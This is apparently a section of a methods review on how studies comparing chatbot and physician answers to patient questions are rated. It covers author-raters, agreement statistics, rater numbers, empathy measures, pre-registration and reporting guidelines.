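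Krichevsky and colleagues also cite a Danish study that complicates the first explanation. Clinicians in that study had sent questions about medicines to a hospital advice service, much as in Hannover. The raters judged GPT-3.5's answer at least as good as the physician's for 39 of 49 questions, and GPT-4's for 48 of 49. Krichevsky and colleagues give that result less weight because the raters were "neither independent nor blinded". The Danish study also used a more lenient criterion, counting ties in the chatbot's favour.

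The contrast between Hannover and the 2023 study shows that using authors as raters does not determine who wins. It does not show that either panel was unbiased, because the two could have leaned in opposite directions. A sceptic could attribute one result to enthusiasm for chatbots and the other to loyalty to a hospital service, but because this kind of explanation can fit any outcome, it is weak evidence of bias in a particular study.

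### The defence of author-raters

Most researchers who use author-raters list this as a limitation without discussing it further. Krichevsky and colleagues also list it, but they defend the practice. They argue that dual roles are "not inherently problematic" if researchers are open about them and use rigorous methods. In their view, only investigators directly involved in the study could supply the range of expertise they needed, and not listing these people as authors would have been misleading because they had made substantial intellectual contributions.

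The argument about expertise is weak for this study. The team wanted raters with different amounts of experience, but one of the three was a resident with one year of practice, and residents are not scarce. Clinical pharmacologists with 23 years of experience are much rarer, but they work at other universities too, and the team notes that most countries have drug information centres. The team could have asked a senior pharmacologist at another German-speaking hospital to rate the answers.

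A better argument for making raters authors is that judging 70 pairs of answers takes a lot of work and deserves recognition. But a study can pay its raters and thank them by name without involving them in writing the paper. The statement of contributions lists two of the three raters, Stefan Engeli and Felix Koop, only under "investigation" and reviewing and editing the text. The third, Krichevsky, also helped to design the study, analyse the data and write the first draft. He clearly belonged among the authors, which is a good reason for someone else to have done his share of the rating.

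A practical objection to this reply is that a small team may have no budget for outside experts, and authorship is often the only reward it can offer. A strict ban on author-raters would therefore prevent some useful studies. As a cheaper compromise, the authors could rate every answer and outsiders could rate a random sample, which would show whether the two groups' ratings differ systematically.

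Disclosure alone does not solve the problem, because readers learn that the scores may be biased but not by how much or in which direction. An experiment with forensic experts suggests that the people making the disclosure may not know either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes how Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues trained experienced psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sexual offenders. The experts later met an attorney and were paid to score case files.

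All 108 experts in the experiment reviewed the same files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give the offenders higher risk scores, and the gap between the groups reached 0.85 standard deviations. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie recalls that when he asked the experts who was most vulnerable to this bias, "everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them". Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

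If the two sides shifted the scores by equal amounts, each moved them by up to about 0.43 standard deviations from a neutral position. A shift that large in the chatbot's favour would be enough to explain the preference for the chatbot over the longest physician answers in the 2023 study, but not the overall 78.6% preference for the chatbot. Scoring an offender's risk is very different from rating an answer, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

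The word "independent" can also make a disclosure less clear. The abstract of the Hannover paper calls the three author-raters "independent and blinded", although the paper later acknowledges that their authorship may have affected their independence. The paper also says that two investigators "not otherwise involved" in the study picked out the most serious errors, but both are authors credited with data curation and validation. One examined only the physicians' answers and the other only the chatbot's, so a difference between the two investigators could look like a difference between the physicians and the chatbot.

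### Degrees of independence

The forensic experts had no stake in any publication, yet they still leaned towards the side they thought had hired them. Using raters who are not authors is therefore only one step towards independence, which also depends on what the raters know and who recruits them.

| Type of rater | Example | What could still bias the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Author who helped to design the study | Faix and Smith in 2023, Krichevsky in Hannover | The hypothesis, the wish to publish, other interests and the team's standards |
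| Author with no credited part in the design | Engeli and Koop in Hannover | Much the same, though they may know less about the hypothesis |
| Author who learns the hypothesis only after scoring | The psychologists in the study by Jonathan and colleagues | Loyalty to the team, shared standards and guesses about the hypothesis |
| Outsider recruited by the authors | A paid specialist from another hospital | Wanting to please the people who hired them, and hints in the briefing |
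| Outsider recruited by a third party | A specialist chosen by a journal, funder or separate research office | The rater's own opinion of AI and own idea of a good answer |

Keeping an author unaware of the hypothesis takes little effort, but the author may still guess it. A psychologist who joins a team known for its work on AI can guess why someone wants treatment plans rated. A cover story like the one Jonathan and colleagues used would help.

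The authors could give the answers and rating instructions to a third party, who would choose the raters, brief them and collect the scores. The raters would not need to know who ran the study or what the authors hoped to find. Even with no stake in the study, they could still be biased about AI, for example if they recognised a chatbot's style and disliked it.

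## How many raters are needed, and who should they be?

Researchers who use outside raters also have to decide how many to recruit, and whether to ask clinicians or patients. In the 2023 study, three raters from a pool of five judged each pair of answers. They were enough to rule out luck as the reason for the chatbot's lead, but too few to show how health professionals in general would choose. Their ratings also didn't show what patients would think.

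### What averaging can fix

Ayers and colleagues averaged their raters' scores, which reduces random error. A rater in a bad mood may mark an answer down, and one who skims may miss a kind remark. If such errors are unrelated across raters, they tend to cancel out. The typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so it is half as large with four raters as with one, and a tenth as large with a hundred.

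Averaging does not remove an error that all the raters share. Suppose every rater adds half a point to any long answer. The average for long answers will then be half a point too high however many raters there are, although it will look more precise as raters are added.

### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters gave the same verdict. It can mislead, because even raters who choose at random will sometimes agree. In this invented example, two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

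| | B chose the chatbot | B chose the physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose the chatbot | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A chose the physician | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agreed on 80 pairs. But each chose the chatbot 80% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most it could have been:

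(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa, used for scales with several steps, counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores. In the example, it is also about 0.38.

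For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. It is close to 1 if raters mostly agree on which answers deserve high scores.

Other statistics measure agreement, and the choice among them can change a reader's impression. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024) had five emergency physicians grade chatbots' advice. The physicians' agreement was 0.486 by Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. In the invented example, AC1 is 0.71, nearly twice as high as kappa for the same 100 pairs.

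### What the Hannover raters agreed about

The three author-raters in Hannover answered four questions about each pair of answers, and Krichevsky and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each question. They considered an alpha of at least 0.8 reliable, 0.667 to 0.8 moderate, and anything lower insufficient.

| What the raters judged | Alpha (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer was better | 0.943 (0.910 to 0.972) | Reliable |
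| Quality of information | 0.789 (0.759 to 0.817) | Moderate |
| Whether there was a factual error | 0.486 (0.391 to 0.582) | Insufficient |
| Quality of language | −0.160 (−0.268 to −0.052) | Insufficient |

The raters agreed less about errors of fact than about which answer was better, partly because they differed in experience. The most senior rater found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, while the resident with four years' experience found errors in 23. The raters also sometimes counted an omission as an error.

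The negative figure for language means the raters disagreed more than they would have if someone had shuffled all their scores. They seem to have used different standards. The senior rater typically gave the physicians 4 and the chatbot 3, while the resident with four years' experience typically gave both 5.

Agreement was highest where the two kinds of answer differed most. All three raters usually gave the physicians' answers a 5 for information and the chatbot's a 2. A gap that wide produces a high alpha when researchers analyse both kinds of answer together, even if the raters disagree about which of the chatbot's answers were best.

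Alpha for preference also depends on how the researchers record the votes. The raters chose the physicians' answer in 207 of 210 comparisons. The published alpha of 0.943 fits those counts if the team recorded whether each rater chose each answer, and if the three votes for the chatbot were on different questions. If the team had recorded each vote as "physician" or "AI", alpha would be about −0.01, which would look like almost no agreement. It would be that low because nearly every vote would be in one category, so chance alone would produce almost complete agreement.

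Raters can agree closely and still have a large bias, as in the wrinkle filler trial. Agreement measures how consistent the scores are, not their validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to measure). The Hannover raters recognised almost every chatbot answer. If they all expected a chatbot to give poor advice about medicines, that expectation could have both raised their agreement and biased their scores.

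### When raters hardly agree

In *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues (2026) asked six spine surgeons to rate two chatbots' answers to ten common questions about curvature of the spine. The surgeons used a four-point scale, from an excellent answer that needed no clarification to an unsatisfactory one that needed a lot. Their ratings showed almost no agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

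Vu-Han and colleagues suggest two explanations. The scale may have been too vague, and the surgeons had no training session before using it, or expert surgeons may really differ about what makes an adequate explanation for a patient. The answers may also have been too alike. The median scores for every question fell between about 2 and 3, and if answers hardly differ in quality, most of the variation in scores comes from the raters.

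The evidence is mixed on whether raters agree more about medicine than about empathy. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), two urologists scored 120 answers to questions about an enlarged prostate. Their weighted kappa was 0.34 for completeness and 0.18 for accuracy, even though they had an answer key for both, and 0.04 for empathetic tone.

By contrast, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, found that raters agreed more on empathy than on medical validity. They asked 30 physicians and nurses to rate explanations written for the families of intensive care patients. The intraclass correlation was 0.283 for empathy and 0.116 for medical validity.

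### How many raters make a reliable score?

If a single rater's scores have an intraclass correlation of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for five rheumatologists who rated AI answers. A single rheumatologist's scores had a correlation of 0.109, and the average of all five had a reliability of 0.379, as the formula predicts. The same formula gives the number of raters each study would have needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target.

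| What the raters scored | One rater | Average of five | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of scoliosis answers (Vu-Han and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 96 |
| Answers about connective tissue disease (Kremer and colleagues) | 0.109 | 0.38 | 33 |
| Medical validity in intensive care (Kokita and colleagues) | 0.116 | 0.40 | 31 |
| Empathy in intensive care (Kokita and colleagues) | 0.283 | 0.66 | 11 |

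Few studies have that many raters, so the score for any single answer is usually unreliable. This is a reason not to read much into the six example exchanges that Ayers and colleagues printed, each scored by three people.

Comparing the AI's average score with the experts' is much easier than scoring a single answer reliably, because random errors also cancel out across questions. The two urologists in the study by Robinson and colleagues barely agreed about the tone of individual answers, but they gave the chatbots an average of 3.2 out of 5 and the physicians 2.4. Five men without medical training rated the same answers and produced almost the same gap, 3.0 against 2.1.

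### How certain is the 78.6%?

Ayers and colleagues give an interval of 75.0% to 81.8% for how often their raters preferred the chatbot. They do not explain how they calculated it, but treating the 585 evaluations as independent gives nearly the same result. The standard error is then √(0.786 × 0.214 ÷ 585), or 1.7 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of 78.6% gives 75.3% to 81.9%.

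The evaluations were not independent, because three raters judged each pair. If one answer is plainly better, all three will probably choose it, and the second and third votes add little information. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance. With three ratings per question and a correlation between them of 0.4, an assumed figure, it is:

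1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8

The 585 evaluations are then worth about 325 independent ones, and the interval widens only slightly, to 74%–83%. If the three raters had always agreed, the study would in effect have had 195 evaluations, and the interval would have been 73%–84%.

These intervals show how the same five raters might have judged other questions. Predicting how other professionals would choose is harder, because the sample is then only five people. Suppose raters' individual preferences for the chatbot have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that one might prefer it 70% of the time and another 90%. The standard error is then 10 ÷ √5, or 4.5 points. With so few raters, the multiplier for a 95% margin of error rises from 1.96 to 2.78, which makes the margin about 12 points.

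| What the interval allows for | Interval around 78.6% |
|---|---|
| Other questions, with all 585 evaluations independent | 75% to 82% |
| Other questions, with three correlated ratings for each | 74% to 83% |
| Other raters, with preferences varying by 10 points | 66% to 91% |

Even the widest interval is well above 50%. Its lower end would reach 50% only if the raters' preferences had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the finding, although a bias shared by the raters still could. The last calculation also assumes that the five raters were a random sample of health professionals, but they had all worked on the same paper.

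More raters would narrow the margin quickly at first. With the same variation between raters, 10 would give a margin of 7 points, 20 a margin of 5, and 50 a margin of 3. Researchers with a fixed number of ratings should therefore spread them over many raters who each rate a few answers.

Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, used questions from r/AskDocs, the same forum that Ayers and colleagues had used. They recruited 52 physicians, mostly in North America, Africa and Asia, and gave each three questions. For each question, the physicians ranked answers by GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician. They ranked GPT-4's answer above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons (78.7%).

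That is almost exactly the 2023 figure, though partly by luck, because the questions and the model were different. Brooks and colleagues treated the rankings as independent. If each physician's three choices were correlated at 0.4, the interval would be about 70% to 87%. This is better evidence than the 2023 study of how other physicians would choose, and it counts against the idea that only the chatbot study's own authors would prefer the chatbot. But the invitation told the physicians they would be comparing AI with doctors, and nobody tested whether they could tell which was which. Physicians who like AI may also have been more willing to take part.

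### Modelling raters and questions together

The design effect is a rough correction. A better approach is a mixed-effects model, which treats both the raters and the questions as samples from larger groups. It splits each score into several parts:

score = overall average + effect of the source + rater's severity + question's effect + rater's own leaning towards AI + random error

The model then estimates the effect of the answer's source while adjusting for the other factors. A rater who is harsh with everyone, or a question that both sides answer poorly, is therefore not counted as a difference between the AI and the experts.

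Vu-Han and colleagues and Kokita and colleagues both fitted models that allowed for differences between questions and in how severe raters were. Neither allowed for differences in how much raters favoured one source, which matter most for generalising to new raters. Many studies do less, and *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, found that several had treated repeated ratings as independent, which makes a sample seem larger than it is.

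The choice of analysis can affect the result when the difference is small. Kokita and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-5's answers and the physicians' in their main analysis, but the result depended on the method. The gap in the 2023 study is so large that a mixed-effects model would be unlikely to remove it. The ratings are public, so anyone could check this. But with only five raters, no model could estimate very precisely how much professionals differ.

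### Who should judge empathy?

Clinicians and patients may mean different things by empathy. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, cite research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience. The review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* notes that studies in this field have relied on proxy raters, people who judge on behalf of the patient.

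A few researchers have asked both groups to rate the same answers. Besides the urology and intensive care researchers, Armbruster and colleagues (2024) did this in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, using 100 real questions from a German website where specialists advise patients.

| Study | Clinicians | Patients or laypeople | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | 2 urologists | 5 men aged 56 to 82 | Both groups found the chatbots more empathetic |
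| Armbruster and colleagues | Physicians | 64 patients | Both groups found ChatGPT more empathetic |
| Kokita and colleagues | 30 physicians and nurses | 15 laypeople | Neither group found a significant difference in empathy between GPT-5 and physicians |
| Kremer and colleagues | 5 rheumatologists | 20 patients | Both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first |

Clinicians broadly agreed with patients or laypeople in all four studies. The last comparison included only automated systems, so it provides no evidence about how AI compares with experts. In the study by Kokita and colleagues, the physicians had instructions to be clear and empathetic, unlike forum volunteers. Both groups of raters in that study gave their highest empathy ratings to a third kind of answer, a GPT-5 draft that a physician had revised.

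Patients and physicians do not always agree when they rate answers. Ruben and colleagues describe a study in which 17 rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as physicians' answers, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's answers lower for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference. With so few raters, the difference could come from the individuals rather than from a general difference between patients and physicians.

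Ruben and colleagues also provide the most direct check on the 2023 study, because they reused 65 of its 195 questions, with both answers to each. They asked American adults to imagine being the patient and to each read one answer and rate its empathy from 1 to 5. Of the 2,484 people they recruited, 1,454 passed checks on whether they had read carefully and remembered who had supposedly written the answer.

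The participants gave the chatbot's answers an average of 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.60. The chatbot scored higher whether participants thought they were reading a physician or a chatbot. These participants had no part in the 2023 study and no medical profession to defend or criticise, so bias among that study's five author-raters is unlikely to be the reason the chatbot scored higher for empathy there.

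The lead was smaller here, at 0.65 points compared with 1.5 in the 2023 study. It was still only about one point when Ruben and colleagues broke their results down by the author that participants had in mind. The author-raters in 2023 may have exaggerated the lead, or professionals may be harder on a curt colleague than the public is. The method could also explain the gap, because the 2023 raters saw the two answers together, which makes a contrast more obvious, whereas each participant here saw only one.

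Another advantage of lay raters is that they may be worse at spotting AI. In the urology study, the five men correctly labelled 54% of the chatbots' answers and 61% of the urologists'. They needed formal blinding less than the Hannover physicians, who almost never mislabelled an answer. The men gave higher marks for tone to answers they thought were human, but they may have guessed that an answer was human because its tone was warm.

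Patients are poorly placed to judge whether medical advice is correct, and Kremer and colleagues warn that fluent writing can make an answer seem more credible than it is. They therefore asked only the rheumatologists to rate medical correctness and only the patients to rate trustworthiness. Both groups rated empathy and how easy the answers were to understand. Kokita and colleagues also asked laypeople about empathy but not about medical validity. Dividing the ratings this way seems sensible, because a single vote for the "better" answer, as in the 2023 study, mixes two kinds of judgement, and neither group is well qualified to make both.

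Laypeople who imagine an illness are still proxies for patients. A healthy volunteer reading about a lump may not react like the person who found it. Recruiting people with the condition brings the ratings closer to those that the patients who asked the questions would give, though these raters were not waiting for a reply themselves.

### One question or ten?

Ayers and colleagues measured empathy with a single untested question. Using one question saves time when each rater has more than a hundred exchanges to read, but nobody can tell whether a rater who gives a 4 is responding to sympathy, clear explanation or mere politeness.

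The raters may also have let one impression influence another. In the 2023 study, scores for quality and empathy correlated at 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for the chatbot's. Some correlation is natural, because a physician who puts more effort into an answer may be both more thorough and kinder. Ruben and colleagues asked participants about empathy, quality, trust, liking and how good the answer was. All five ratings followed the same pattern, so participants may have been rating their general liking for the answer each time.

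The main alternative is a validated scale, whose developers have tested whether its questions give consistent results and measure what they are meant to. The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure has ten items on matters such as listening, understanding and sharing decisions. Patients score each from 1 to 5, for a total between 10 and 50. Using ten items averages out some of the random error in a patient's answers, much as using ten raters would.

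The 2026 review describes an Italian study by Maida and colleagues in which 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis used CARE to compare ChatGPT's answers with neurologists'. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, or about 0.14 points on each of the ten items, which is roughly a tenth of the lead for empathy in the 2023 study. The difference is statistically significant but so small that a patient might not notice it.

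The scale is only one possible reason for the contrast, since the raters were patients and the human answers came from neurologists instead of forum volunteers. The review is also inconsistent about whether the patients knew which answers were ChatGPT's. Still, the two results show that saying a chatbot scored "significantly higher" for empathy means little without the size of the difference and the scale.

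CARE's developers designed it for face-to-face consultations, and a rater can hardly tell from one written reply how well a doctor listened. For this reason, Kokita and colleagues gave their raters a translation of CARE as a guide to what empathy involves, but asked for a single score from 1 to 5. The guide may help raters consider the same things, but it does not make the single score a validated measure.

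Researchers could instead develop scales for written answers. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tests a general rubric for health care AI that has ten separate domains, including empathy. In a trial on health questions from Reddit, GPT-5 did significantly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on empathy and on giving references, a difference that an overall preference would have hidden.

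Narrower questions can also improve agreement. Ruben and colleagues trained 11 student assistants, who were not authors and did not know the study's aims, to look for 13 specific features in the answers from the 2023 study, including reassurance, validation of the patient's feelings and signs of hurry. Agreement between the assistants was excellent, whereas the urologists' agreement on tone was near zero.

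The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed. On a three-point scale for seeming hurried, the physicians' answers averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's averaged 1.11. The chatbot also offered more reassurance and validation, but those gaps were much smaller. The 2023 raters may therefore have given physicians lower empathy scores partly because the physicians were short of time.

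## What does pre-registration prevent?

Researchers who measure empathy in several ways can report whichever result looks best. Neither blinding nor independent raters can prevent this, because the researchers choose what to report after the raters have finished. Pre-registration lets readers spot the choice by comparing the plan with the paper.

The 2023 study's lack of a registered plan probably matters less for its main result than its weak blinding or its use of authors as raters. The preference for the chatbot was too large to have come from choosing a favorable analysis. Registration matters more when differences are small, as they often are in newer studies that compare one chatbot with another.

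### What researchers fix in advance

| What the plan fixes | What researchers could do without it |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome, the one measure that decides the result | Measure preference, quality and empathy, then lead with the most striking |
| Sample size | Add questions or raters until the result looks convincing |
| Stopping rule | Check the results repeatedly and stop at a favourable moment |
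| Analysis | Try averages, cut-offs and subgroups, then report the one that works |

Testing repeatedly as data come in raises the chance of a false positive. If two kinds of answer are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. That chance rises to about 14% if a team tests at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a result is significant.

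A vague plan offers little protection. Trialists who follow *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* have to state how they turned each measurement into a result, for example as an average or a proportion. In the 2023 study, the chatbot's average empathy score was 1.7 times the physicians', but the share of its answers rated empathetic or very empathetic was almost ten times theirs (45.1% against 4.6%). Both figures are correct, and a team that had planned only to "compare empathy" could have presented either as its main result.

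In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a policy of considering a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. Registrations then rose substantially, but many journals outside the committee were slower to require registration. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a 2014 survey in which 78 of 168 prominent medical journals required it, and a 2019 survey in which 53 of 82 surgical journals required it in advance.

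The editors' policy covers clinical trials. Ayers and colleagues enrolled no patients and only had raters score written answers, so the policy did not require them to register their study.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

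All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, but none of the earlier teams had. The earlier teams could therefore have measured many outcomes and presented the most successful as their primary outcome. In 23% of the earlier papers, the researchers did not identify a primary outcome.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials might have looked successful, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

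However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared drugs with other effective treatments, a harder test than a placebo, but the share using a placebo had hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

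Another reason for doubt is that Kaplan and Irvin required only that trials be registered before publication. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000. Two were published in 2000, so their registry entries almost certainly did not predate the data. A late entry can still discourage researchers from switching outcomes if they have not yet seen the results, but it protects less well than a plan made before the trial begins.

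A change in what the trials measured does not seem to explain the decline. Many of the earlier trials measured things a drug can shift fairly easily, such as blood pressure or artery width. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share that found a benefit also fell, by a rough count, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

An 8% success rate is also low for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Something particular to the institute's trials, or chance in a sample of 25, may have made the fall look steeper.

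Registration also lets readers check for outcome switching by comparing the registered outcomes with the published ones. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, selective reporting within trials is well documented, and there is evidence that registration deters it. But a registry entry does not stop anyone from switching outcomes, and it works only if a reviewer, editor or reader looks it up.

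### Ten tests and one lucky result

Suppose an AI's answers and the experts' are equally good, and a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Half of the false positives would favour the experts, so a team interested only in a win for the AI has a 22% chance of finding one.

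| Independent tests | At least one false positive | At least one favouring the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Real outcomes are rarely independent. In the 2023 study, for example, quality and empathy scores were correlated. Ten correlated tests are less likely to produce at least one false alarm than ten independent ones. Researchers can also correct for the number of tests, most simply by lowering the significance threshold for each of the ten from 5% to 0.5%. But a correction works only if they count every test they ran, and without a registered plan readers cannot know whether the paper left any out.

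### Choices open to a team comparing AI with experts

A team makes choices that can influence the result long before it runs a statistical test. Most of these choices have several reasonable options, so a researcher can pick a favourable one without meaning to cheat.

| Choice | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Questions | Common worries may suit a chatbot, and unusual cases a specialist |
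| Model version | An older model may make the experts look better |
| Prompt | A request for a kind, careful answer may raise the AI's scores |
| Length instruction | Without one, the AI may write several times as much as the expert |
| Regenerated answers | The team can keep the first answer or the best of several |
| Human reply | A forum post, a hospital's formal reply and an answer written for the study differ greatly |
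| Scale thresholds | "Good" can mean a score of at least 4, or only a 5 |
| Exclusions | The team can drop odd questions, failed answers or careless raters |

Two recent comparisons of chatbots show how much such choices can matter. In *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, Luo, Cao and Ding (2026) entered 15 popular search terms about a foreskin condition into four chatbots. The difference between the chatbots in overall quality, rated on a five-point scale, was barely significant (p = 0.049). It was no longer significant (p = 0.161) when the researchers left out "circumcision" and "balanitis", two terms broad enough to bring up information on other subjects.

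Luo and colleagues reported both results. A less careful team could have waited to see the scores before deciding whether the two terms belonged in the study, and could have defended either decision. Luo and colleagues also call this check "prespecified" in one place, although they added it while revising the paper. Without a public record of when they specified it, readers cannot tell what "prespecified" means here.

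The other example concerns the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five dental clinicians judged 150 answers about mouth ulcers. They considered 16 potentially unsafe, and the number did not differ significantly between the five chatbots. The researchers then tried two other definitions of "unsafe".

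| Definition of "unsafe" | Unsafe answers | p |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 16 | 0.565 |
| Minor problems left out | 11 | 0.078 |
| Three weeks, not two, allowed before an ulcer needs checking | 15 | 0.753 |

None of these results is significant, so the conclusion stands. Still, a change in five answers took the comparison from no sign of a difference to near significance. Wang and colleagues label both alternatives as exploratory.

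### Why cheap answers make a dated plan more useful

Repeating a drug trial takes years and new patients, and the trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each cost more than half a million dollars a year. A chatbot can write another answer in seconds for almost nothing, and nobody outside the research team will know that the first one existed.

Selecting the best of several chatbot answers could make a chatbot look much better than an equally good physician. Suppose that their answers vary in quality to the same extent. The team generates four chatbot answers to each question, keeps the one raters would like most and compares it with a single answer from the physician. The physician's answer has a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five, so raters would prefer the chatbot's answer 80% of the time, slightly more often than in the 2023 study.

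| Chatbot answers per question | Preference for the chatbot if the team keeps the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

In practice the effect would be smaller, because a chatbot's answers to the same question tend to resemble one another and the raters will not always share the team's preference. Nothing in the paper by Ayers and colleagues suggests that they selected answers in this way.

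A team can prevent this kind of selection by stating in advance how many answers it will generate and which it will keep. Miao, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a good rule in *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*. They kept the first complete answer to each question and asked again only after a technical failure, such as a blank reply. They did not regenerate answers that were wrong, short or badly written.

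In a comparison of AI and expert answers, a registration date is weaker evidence that the plan came before the results than it is in a drug trial, where researchers cannot have results before they enrol anyone. A team can try its questions on a chatbot, look at the answers and then register the study. To guard against this, the team could have an outsider generate the answers after the registration date and publish the full log.

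### Would registration have changed the 2023 result?

Selective analysis is an unlikely explanation for the 78.6% preference. If the raters had no preference, a result based on 585 evaluations, statistically equivalent to roughly 325 independent ones, would typically differ from 50% by about 2.8 points. Even the most favourable of ten such results would usually be around 54%.

The other results are also evidence against selective reporting. The chatbot led on every summary measure, so the researchers did not need to search for a favourable one. They also published the comparisons with longer physician answers, which weakened their headline figure.

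Their sample-size calculation is hard to reproduce. With 200 single preferences, the chance of detecting a 55-to-45 split would be only about 30%, not 80%. The published figure is roughly right if the researchers counted all 600 planned ratings as independent and tested for a difference in one direction only. A registered analysis plan would have shown how they did the calculation, but the gap they found is so large that the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

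The choice of what to compare had much more influence. The researchers compared ChatGPT's answers, which had no length limit, with volunteers' brief forum posts. Pre-registration would have recorded when they made that choice, but it would not have made the comparison fairer. A team can register an unfair comparison, follow its plan exactly and still get a misleading result.

### What the reporting guidelines require

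Huo and colleagues developed the CHART guideline by reviewing 137 studies of chatbot health advice, surveying 531 people and holding three meetings of a 48-member panel. The checklist has 12 items with 39 parts. It does not cover randomised trials. Researchers reporting those trials should also use CONSORT. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version.

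| What authors should report | CHART (2025) | CONSORT (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | No item | Registry, number and date |
| Protocol | The study protocol | Where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
| Outcomes | The measures used and the definition of success | Prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, defined in detail |
| Changes of plan | No item | Important changes, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, with reasons |
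| Sample size | How the team chose it | The same, with all assumptions and any rules for stopping early |
| Blinding | Whether raters knew which chatbot they were judging | Who was blinded, and how |

CONSORT did not explicitly require reports to list unplanned analyses as changes to the trial until 2025, when Hopewell and colleagues added them to the item on changes. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of AI systems, adds 14 items, including the version of the system and how people used its output. None of them concerns registration or the blinding of raters.

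CHART is weaker than CONSORT on planning because its checklist has no item for registration, although the group behind it encourages researchers to register a protocol and to say so if they had none. The difference may matter, because researchers tend to report what a checklist includes. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items, although this does not prove that the endorsement was the cause.

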